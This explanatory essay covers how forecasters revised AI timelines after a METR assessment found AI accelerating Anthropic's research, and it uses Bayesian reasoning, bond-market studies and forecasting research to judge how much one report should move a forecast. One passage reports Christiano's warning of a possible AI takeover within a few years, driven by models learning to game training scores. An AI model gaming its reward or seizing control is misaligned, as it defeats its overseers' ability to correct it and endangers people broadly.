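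METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power for training models didn't explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Applying the 80% to the main calculation gives a rough estimate of the speed-up due to AI:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times.

METR reports that Anthropic said it redacted so much of the evidence to avoid helping other AI developers. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that there is a stronger case than METR could publish. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not convince everyone who saw it.

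*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want investors to hear that it is improving quickly. But Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence that AI was speeding up its own development was likely to bring more calls for regulation.

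### The first two weeks

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), published the next day, Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment. The policy calls this threshold "dramatic acceleration" and defines it as observed or expected progress, plausibly due to AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much to research. Anthropic had told investors only that it might soon meet this threshold. METR's central estimate is right at the threshold, so the published numbers don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

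In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Cotra also noted that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, implies superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, published new forecasts on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues said they had hurried because of the urgency and might have made some modelling errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

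Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up from AI of at least 1.7 times by November. They now all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI with the best human researchers in the world. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

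They checked these dates with several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line puts the superhuman researcher in 2027. Extending the growth in tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's 1.7, the median was February 2027. These methods are only partly independent, since they rely heavily on Anthropic's data and METR's interpretation of it.

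Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, went further in a series of talks that month, warning in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The concern is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano said on Patel's podcast that a takeover was possible within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. "Possible" could mean 2% or 40%, so a year without a takeover wouldn't show that this warning was wrong.

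Mowshowitz thought people were right to move towards earlier dates but that some were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He was also puzzled that so many people were surprised, because Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before METR's report. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz thought many of these people were correcting an old mistake rather than responding to news.

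### Did people react too strongly to METR's report?

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely agreed with it, then changed his mind. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives five reasons. The first is that METR measured progress in AI research, not towards superintelligence. An AI that outperforms every AI researcher might still be mediocre at law, medicine or running a company if it needs data from those fields that it can't get quickly.

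Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks a superhuman AI researcher would soon build AI that outperforms experts in every field. METR's report contains no evidence on which of them is right. So readers who already agreed with Mowshowitz had good reason to change their predicted date for superintelligence, while those who expected other fields to lag far behind had much less.

Tadepalli also thinks that computing power explains more of the speed-up than METR allowed. METR had ruled out computing power for training as the main cause, but companies also need it for experiments, where researchers test ideas on a smaller scale. A model by Greenblatt treats software progress as proportional to

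(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Doubling the computing power for experiments makes software progress 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast, even if nobody works any faster. Tadepalli calculates that progress as a whole would be 1.24 times as fast if this computing power were growing at twice its usual trend. Computing power for experiments probably did grow faster than usual, because a company has a strong reason to let its researchers run more experiments when they become more productive.

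In the later post *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration once R&D compute is included. A share of exactly 50% would reduce the speed-up due to AI from about 1.7 times to 1.45. That is much less surprising than 1.7, but still higher than Greenblatt had expected.

However, the argument partly depends on what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for that part of the speed-up. The difference matters for predicting whether progress will keep accelerating, mainly because computing power costs money and takes time to build, so its growth could slow even while the models improve. It also matters for policy, because Tadepalli argues that his result favours regulations that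 limit computing power for research.

### How much faster do researchers work with AI?

The evidence that AI makes Anthropic's researchers much faster is partly self-reported. METR described informal Slack polls in which staff chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. The reported speed-up reached 12 times in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra and Tadepalli had both used them to show that AI alone could account for the acceleration.

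Tadepalli later worked out what such numbers would imply. If AI makes each researcher seven times as fast, research labour in Greenblatt's model contributes 7^0.55 ≈ 2.9 times as much to software progress. Losing that AI would then slow a company's progress as much as losing 91% of its computing power for experiments, because 0.09^0.45 ≈ 1/2.9. Tadepalli also calculates that the company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI, and doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree with either statement.

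OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, this means AI makes a researcher only about 1.3 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by 10% to 12%. Tadepalli suspects the true effect is somewhat larger. GPT-5.2 was already useful for research, and the answers leave out its contribution.

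The amount of code people produce gives another estimate. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that, if the new code is as good and concise as the old, AI coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' total output, even though coding is only part of research. AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

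In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers. The same caution should apply when a survey points towards more acceleration.

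Tadepalli's fourth reason is that Google DeepMind, which many people had stopped counting as a leading company, caught up when it released its new Gemini models in the autumn. If AI models now do much of the work of improving AI, the companies with the best internal models should be pulling ahead. Tadepalli admits that Google DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, so this is only modest evidence against AI models doing much of that work.

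Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that people moved so readily towards earlier dates, and describes posts from people who felt physically ill after reading METR's report. Many forecasters moved to later dates in 2025 when progress seemed slower, which partly addresses this concern. Of the forecasters tracked in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), only Todd moved to an earlier date that year, while Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community all moved later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved earlier.

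So these forecasters do sometimes respond to reassuring evidence. But they read the same posts and rely heavily on the same measurements, so they are likely to make the same errors. When a dozen forecasters shift their predictions in the same direction after one report, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had reached that conclusion separately.

### How the AI 2027 authors moved their dates

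The AI Futures Project has published forecasts often enough over a year and a half to show how the same people responded to news. Its forecasts use two main milestones besides the superhuman researcher. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

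| Date | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding 3–5 years later than in the AI 2027 model | AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in time horizons, and impressive new models |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder median to November 2027 (Kokotajlo) and January 2030 (Lifland) | New methods using coding speed-ups and revenue |
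| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all authors) | METR's report on Anthropic |

The scenario's title caused confusion from the start. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the rapid take-off of AI had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out in April 2025. The authors kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a clarification by the authors, when they later pushed their forecasts back, several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing that most likely year with the new median.

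The move in December 2025 was still large. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributed much of it to expecting a smaller speed-up from AI before coding was fully automated. METR's report contradicted that expectation 11 months later.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained the first move back. Kokotajlo had assumed faster growth in time horizons. Because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one. The lower target requires log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 fewer doublings, or about six months less at the four months per doubling that Kokotajlo then assumed. The whole move was about a year and a half, so an impression of one model may account for roughly a third of it. The impression may have been correct, but it is much harder for others to check than a measured time horizon.

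The authors also gave weight to evidence from outside the tests. Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the authors did, but the authors gave this only a little weight because many other researchers expected it later.

By August they had a method that didn't depend on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues start from coding uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI, and assume that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

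log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

and gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was six months earlier, after combining this approach with others.

The present uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 in an April survey, while a METR study published in February measured only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. If the present uplift were 1.04, the same calculation would give spring 2030. That is only two years later than Kokotajlo's date, although his gain of 1 is 25 times METR's 0.04. The forecast therefore depends much more on the assumption that the gain will keep doubling than on how much AI helps today.

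The authors also disagreed with each other. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. Three months later, they all expected the harder milestone of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This was a moderate change for Kokotajlo, who had given that milestone a 50% chance before 2029. Lifland had put even the easier milestone at 2030, so the same report changed his forecast much more.

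The dates they gave in late 2025 now look too late, unless the recent acceleration proves temporary. They have been unusually open about what they changed and why, and careful forecasters should move their dates as evidence arrives. But a reader who planned around each new date would have relaxed in December 2025 and panicked in November 2026. A reader who kept a wide range of dates in mind throughout would have needed to change much less.

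### Bond prices around new models

Investors have money at stake when they react to new models. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) study US government bonds before and after 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose bonds because these aren't directly connected to AI. An AI company's shares might rise just because investors expect it to make more profit, but the interest rate on long-term government bonds depends on what investors expect for the whole economy.

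Economic theory predicts that interest rates will rise if investors expect much faster growth. People who think they will be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Rates should also rise if investors fear extinction, because they have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see.

Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. Bond yields (the annual return on a bond at its current price) fell on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities around a model release, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond with no interest payments by about 1%. Yields usually started to fall up to three weeks before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

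Many other things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often a change this large would occur by chance. They picked 30 random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated this 5,000 times. Over the period from 15 trading days before a date to 15 after it, changes as extreme as the real ones occurred only about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of different bonds tested. With 30 trading days on each side, the figure was 13%, which is not statistically significant. A second method, which kept the release dates and shifted the bond data in time, gave 8% for the shorter period and 15% for the longer one. This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that yields move unusually around releases.

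Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, and only those falls were statistically significant. If investors saw the other 13 releases as bad news, yields should have risen around them, but they didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases may have been mildly good news overall, because forecasts on other AI questions tended to move earlier around them.

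In a simple model of investors' behaviour, a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual growth would explain the average fall. At that rate, thirty releases would have reduced expected growth by about 1.5 points, more than half of normal US growth. It seems unlikely that investors became so pessimistic while they were investing heavily in AI. The same model could explain the falls if each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. But it would be strange for a better AI model to make both seem less likely.

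Yields could also fall without investors expecting less growth. People who hold safe bonds might save more because they expect to lose out while shareholders capture most of the gains from AI. Wealthy people save a large part of their income, so if AI makes them richer, demand for safe investments rises. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields are bad news about growth. Kung's research suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right.

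In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added open models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. When he combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors can't simply be responding to how good AI has become, and may care about who will profit from it.

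Björkegren found no meaningful difference between cases where Metaculus forecasts moved earlier and cases where they moved later, although Andrews and Farboodi's main result depends on that split. The two studies use different methods and samples of models, and both cover few releases. Björkegren also found similar movements in corporate bonds. This fits poorly with the idea that AI news makes government debt safer, though corporate yields usually follow government yields anyway.

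Investors usually treat a new model as good news for the AI industry. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), shares that tend to move with AI news returned about 1.1 percentage points more than shares that don't in the three days around the average release from a leading developer. The difference was about 0.3 points for 36 releases from other developers. R1 was an exception, but a three-day window around its release would miss the fall in Nvidia's shares, which came a week later.

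## How much should one release or report change a forecast?

One release or report should usually change a forecast only a little. Someone who is evenly split between two views of how fast AI is improving might reasonably raise their confidence in the faster view from 50% to 59% after one model that fits it. After a year of growth at the faster pace, that confidence could reasonably reach 96%. A single result can settle a question if one side had almost ruled it out and nobody can doubt that it happened.

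### One release compared with a year

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds you gave before the news, and the posterior odds are the odds you should give after it. At 50%, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so news with a likelihood ratio of 3 makes the posterior odds 3 to 1, or 75%. The same news raises a 10% forecast (1 to 9) to 25% (3 to 9).

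Here is an invented example. AI's ability on some measure doubles either every four months or every seven, and you think the two are equally likely. Measurements of the growth are typically wrong by half a doubling. Four months after you start, the fast trend predicts one doubling and the slow trend predicts 0.57. A new model comes out, and testers measure a growth of exactly one doubling. If the errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio depends on the gap between the two predictions and the size of the error:

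e^(gap² ÷ (2 × error²)) = e^(0.43² ÷ (2 × 0.5²)) ≈ 1.4

The table shows what happens if growth stays exactly on the fast trend.

| Months | Fast trend predicts | Slow trend predicts | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 doubling | 0.57 doublings | 1.4 | 59% |
| 8 | 2 doublings | 1.14 doublings | 4.3 | 81% |
| 12 | 3 doublings | 1.71 doublings | 27 | 96% |

The gap triples from the first row to the last while the error stays the same. Because the gap is squared, the exponent becomes nine times as large. Three models released in the same week would add much less evidence, because the trends would have had no time to separate.

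One release can also support the wrong trend. Even if the fast trend is right, the measurement after four months has a one-in-three chance of falling closer to the slow trend. After a year, the chance is one in ten.

Real measurements can be less precise than the example assumes. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which implies a typical error of almost one doubling. With an error that large, a result exactly on the fast trend after four months has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and raises the probability of that trend from 50% to 53%.

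A forecast of harm should move even less. The Forecasting Research Institute's median experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If you treat the two trends in the example as those two scenarios, raising the probability of the fast trend from 50% to 59% raises the risk of catastrophe from 6% to 6.7%. A year of fast growth raises it to 9.7%.

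The likelihood ratio compares only the explanations you thought of. If testers measured five doublings in a year, the ratio would favour the fast trend by about 800,000 to one, even though that trend predicted only three. That would be a reason to look for a third explanation, such as an even faster trend or a broken test.

### When one result is enough

Imagine that at the start of 2026 an optimist gave a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and a sceptic gave 1%. A solution is 30 times as likely on the optimist's view, so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should become 97% confident in the optimist after seeing one. If the year had passed without a solution, that outcome would have been only about 1.4 times as likely on the sceptic's view (0.99 ÷ 0.70), and the same person's confidence in the optimist would have fallen only from 50%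 to 41%.

The solution is very informative because the sceptic had almost ruled it out and a computer-checked proof leaves little doubt about what happened. It shows that AI can do this kind of mathematics. But it may not resolve disagreements about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because people on both sides may have already agreed about the mathematics.

An estimate is much weaker evidence than a proof, even if it is just as surprising. The most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times by November 2026, the speed-up the group then inferred from METR's report. If a rival model had given 40%, and everyone could see the speed-up directly, the evidence would favor the rival by 10 to 1. That would raise a 50% probability that the rival was right to 91%.

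But METR might get such a result when the true speed-up is smaller. Suppose it would report one 70% of the time if the speed-up is that large and 15% of the time if it isn't. The chance of seeing the report is then

0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.15 ≈ 17% under the old model, and

0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 37% under the rival.

The ratio falls from 10 to about 2.2, so a 50% probability rises only to 68%. The 70% and 15% are made up, but a modest chance of a false alarm always makes a surprising result much weaker evidence. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong, as forecasters should after a surprise, but reached no firm conclusion.

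### Expecting to be more worried later

Your current probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold after seeing new evidence. If you expected the evidence to raise it on average, you would already have a reason to raise it now.

The Millennium Prize example shows how this works. Someone evenly split between the optimist and the sceptic should expect a solution with a probability of 15.5%, halfway between 30% and 1%. There is then a 15.5% chance of ending up at 97% for the optimist and an 84.5% chance of ending up at 41%:

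0.155 × 97% + 0.845 × 41% ≈ 50%.

So the direction of the change is fairly predictable, but the likely small fall balances the unlikely large rise.

Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) discusses people who become much more worried about AI each time they try a new model. Their reaction makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But if they can already tell that the next model will make them more worried, they should be more worried now.

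Carlsmith's example is a person who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their risk estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Many people would say something much lower, because GPT-6 is still abstract to them. They might guess 20% if it is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18%, and then jump to 50% when they meet it. Carlsmith points out that someone could make money from this inconsistency. Ask the person now to agree to sell, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. They expect to value the ticket at $20, so they accept a price of $30. When the time comes they think it is worth $50 and have to sell it for $30. (Nobody could collect after a real catastrophe, but the reasoning is still inconsistent.)

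The chance that your probability will ever double can't be more than one in two, and the chance that it will ever grow tenfold can't be more than one in ten. If you are at 1% and think there is a 20% chance that you will reach 10%, those cases alone bring your average future forecast to 2%, twice your current forecast. The rule is strictest for people who give tiny numbers. Carlsmith cites the sceptic David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that forecast should see at most a 0.01% chance of ever finding evidence that justifies 0.2%. The rule also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

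Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI is built. He realised he would be much more scared than an 8% risk warrants if he were facing such a system, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

His argument has limits, most of which he points out himself. People can sometimes expect to become more worried without being inconsistent. In an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign after one mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You will probably pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%.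 Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe should similarly expect to worry somewhat more as AGI gets closer. But the risk in the boat rises by only two percentage points. If you jump to 50% when there is no sign, you have also changed your mind about the size of the waterfall, and the missing sign is not evidence about its size.

The argument also depends on your later reaction being more accurate than your present view. A person with a phobia of flying knows that the plane will seem much more dangerous once they board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future view of AI more than his present one, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call.

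Forecasters shouldn't keep an old number just to look consistent. If you said 0.1% last year and now think 10% is right, the most likely explanation is that you chose last year's number carelessly. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and using the better number.

### Forecasts that swing back and forth

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test for cases where a forecaster's numbers look erratic but nobody knows what the right numbers would have been. The test uses only the forecasts themselves, comparing how much they moved with how much more certain the forecaster became.

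Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% (0.25) and zero when the answer is known. For a forecaster who handles evidence correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the probability goes from p to q in one step, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

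The average value of q is p, for the reason given above, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Two coin tosses illustrate the rule. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to 0%, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50%, and the second toss moves it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

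Now take someone whose probability of AGI by 2035 goes 40%, 25%, 45%, 30%, 50% as four big stories come out. The movement is

0.15² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.20² = 0.125.

The forecaster seems to have overreacted, because they changed their mind four times and their uncertainty still rose slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25.

One series like this proves little, though, because the rule is about averages, and real evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. Under the limit on growing probabilities, a forecaster at 25% has at most a 25/45 chance of reaching 45%, and similar limits apply to the other three steps. Multiplying all four limits gives 21%, so a perfectly rational forecaster could go through swings this wide as often as one time in five. A longer series is much more suspicious. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader calculates that going from 20% to 30% and back ten times should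 have a probability of at most 0.5%.

The test becomes useful with many questions. If 200 independent questions all start at 50%, the total movement by the time they resolve should be about 50. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a total above 85 would be suspicious even on very cautious assumptions. When they applied a more practical version of the test to over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was 20% higher than it should have been. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In a large sports-betting market, movement was about right. The test would be harder to apply to AI forecasts because one new model can affect dozens of questions at once, so the questions are far from independent.

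Forecasts may swing partly because people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at a time. Grace suggested this explanation to Carlsmith, who describes finding the case for catastrophe obvious on some days and oddly specific on others. A forecaster with this problem might do better to average answers from several days than to publish the latest one.

### Dates that keep slipping

A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later every year without the forecaster making a mistake. If AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about 6.6 years away, because 0.9^6.6 ≈ 0.5. A forecaster whose median is 2033 now will move it to 2034 next year if AGI hasn't arrived.

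The probability that an event happens by a fixed date behaves differently. Suppose AGI has a 47% chance of arriving within six years, including a 10% chance in the first year. If the first year passes without it, the chance of meeting the same deadline falls to 41%. The average, weighted by likelihood, is still 47%, because there was a 10% chance that AGI would arrive that year and the probability would rise to 100%. Most forecasts of this kind should therefore fall gradually until the event happens, if it does.

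The slip can be much faster when the forecaster is unsure how hard AGI is. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be close, with a 30% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 3% chance each year. The median is then a little over five years away. There is a 63% chance that three years pass without AGI. If they do, the hard case becomes much more probable, and the median is then about 12 and a half years away. The predicted date has moved back about ten years in three, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

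The common joke that human-level AI has been 20 years away for decades is weaker evidence against forecasters than it seems, because a constant median of 20 years leaves a one-in-eight chance that it won't arrive within 60 years. However, a constant yearly chance can't excuse a forecaster forever. If someone gives 10% a year and nothing happens for 30 years, their forecast gave that outcome only a 4% chance, so they were probably wrong about the 10%.

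The movement test doesn't work on median dates either. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no series of changing expected values is suspicious by itself, because the right amount of movement depends on how wide a range of outcomes the forecaster had in mind. The same is true of medians. A move from 2029 to 2034 is large for someone whose range was 2028 to 2031, but small for someone whose range reached 2070. A much better way to judge whether someone overreacted to news is to track their probability of AGI by a fixed year.

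### Weak evidence, strong evidence and small steps

People tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, according to Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In their main experiment, 500 participants saw one card from a deck that was either green, with more spades than diamonds, or purple, with more diamonds than spades. They then estimated how likely each deck was. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence by changing the mix of cards.

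Almost everyone adjusted their answers in the right direction, but the adjustments depended too little on how lopsided the decks were. People overreacted when the more common suit made up less than 60% of a deck, and treated the weakest evidence as twice as strong as it was. They underreacted when that suit made up more than about 67%, and made no consistent error in between.

In the doubling example, the single release has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, the same as a card from a deck with 59% of one suit (59/41). That is just inside the range where people overreact. The year of growth is like a card from a deck with 96% of one suit, which is far into the range where people underreact.

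Augenblick and colleagues suggest this happens because people know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they guess that it is moderately strong. The pattern also appears outside card games. Basketball fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter, when it is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to one in the fourth. Prices of options on the US stock market moved too much when the outcome was months away, but not in the last two weeks.

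The AI record looks similar, in that commentators drew large conclusions from DeepSeek's R1 and from GPT-5, while forecasters gave too little weight to years of steady growth on benchmarks. But the explanation applies only when people can tell which way the evidence points, and they disagreed about which way GPT-5 pointed. When the direction is unclear, Augenblick and colleagues expect people to react too little.

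Good forecasters change their forecasts often and by small amounts. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who forecast 481 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. The average participant made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, who worked in teams, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time.

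A typical participant had a Brier score of 0.18, where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Participants who changed their forecasts by only 10 percentage points at a time would score about 0.165, and those who changed them by 31 points would score about 0.195. People who updated more often were also more accurate, by a similar amount.

Small changes were mostly a sign that the first forecast had been good and needed little correction, so they don't show that cutting every change in half makes a forecast better. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the results as if everyone had moved 20% to 30% further each time, final accuracy improved by 0.3%. Frequent updating seems to have been more useful in itself. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than other people but became more accurate than them as the questions went on.

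This result and the 20% excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in very similar data could both be true. The recalculation scored only each person's last forecast, while the movement test counts every change along the way. Forecasters could have revised their forecasts too much and still finished too close to 50%.

People can learn the habit to some extent. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of forecasting training, and they report in Scientific American that the trained participants later made smaller, more frequent and more accurate updates. The training covered how to use past frequencies and combine conflicting information, and wasn't meant to make updates smaller. The tournament's questions typically lasted under three months, so nobody knows how well the training carries over to forecasts about 2035.

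### What to do when the next model comes out

These results suggest a short procedure.

1. Before the release, write down what would surprise you. In the doubling example, if the best time horizon today is 27 hours, you should give an 80% chance to a measurement between roughly 29 and 75 hours four months from now. Almost no growth and nearly a tripling would both be unsurprising. Without a written range, either could easily look like a turning point.

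2. Compare the result with the trend, as Ryan Greenblatt did after GPT-5, and ignore how it compares with the publicity.

3. Ask which link in the argument the result bears on, since it may affect several links by different amounts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, does this for METR's findings at Anthropic. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, made a strong update towards AI soon automating AI research, but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He thinks the report shows that better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. It says less about whether extra labour is enough without extra computing power, so he concludes that an explosion "could still go either way".

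4. Count overlapping reports once. Enke and Zimmermann (2017), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found in experiments that many people double-count information when several sources repeat it, which makes their beliefs swing too much. If five articles discuss one result with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 and you treat each as new, you go from 50% to 86% instead of 59%. In the same way, the many analyses of METR's November report can help you interpret it, but they aren't new measurements.

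5. Look again after independent tests. A developer chooses which scores to announce, so they deserve a larger allowance for error than an outside evaluator's. The second look will often matter more than the first.

The third step can produce changes in opposite directions. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argued that steady progress in 2025 made a fast trend more likely to last for years, which favours automated AI research by 2033, but that the absence of a sudden jump made automation by 2029 less likely. The second consideration was stronger, so Greenblatt lowered both probabilities, though the one for 2033 fell by only five percentage points.

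### Acting before the evidence is in

However, AI may advance too far while forecasters wait for more data. In the doubling example, it takes a year to become 96% sure of the fast trend, and AI's ability grows eightfold in that time. Lifland and colleagues think a pause or a large slowdown is "incredibly urgent" if AI is going to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, a government that waits for a year of clear data will act too late.

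People can take precautions without being convinced that the harm will happen. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on its cost and the size of the harm as well as the probability. Say a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model would cause $10 billion of damage. Delaying the release for more tests would cost $200 million, and cancelling it would cost $2 billion. If either step would prevent the damage, delaying is worthwhile when the chance is above 2%, and cancelling when it is above 20%. If a worrying report then raises the estimate from 5% to 7%, the company should still delay the release and still not cancel it.

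If AI ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in the two weeks that a METR evaluation might take, but almost triples in six months. So waiting for a quick independent test usually carries little risk, but waiting for a long-running trend to become clear can be very risky. Precautions that take little effort and can be reversed make the most sense early on, when the evidence is weakest.

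Companies and governments can decide in advance what will trigger a precaution. For example, Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra describes it, requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the speed-up, not a proven one. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI was responsible could agree that the company has met this condition and should take the precautions that follow. The policy took effect in July 2026, before METR began its assessment, so people could argue about whether the evidence met the threshold without also arguing about where to set it.
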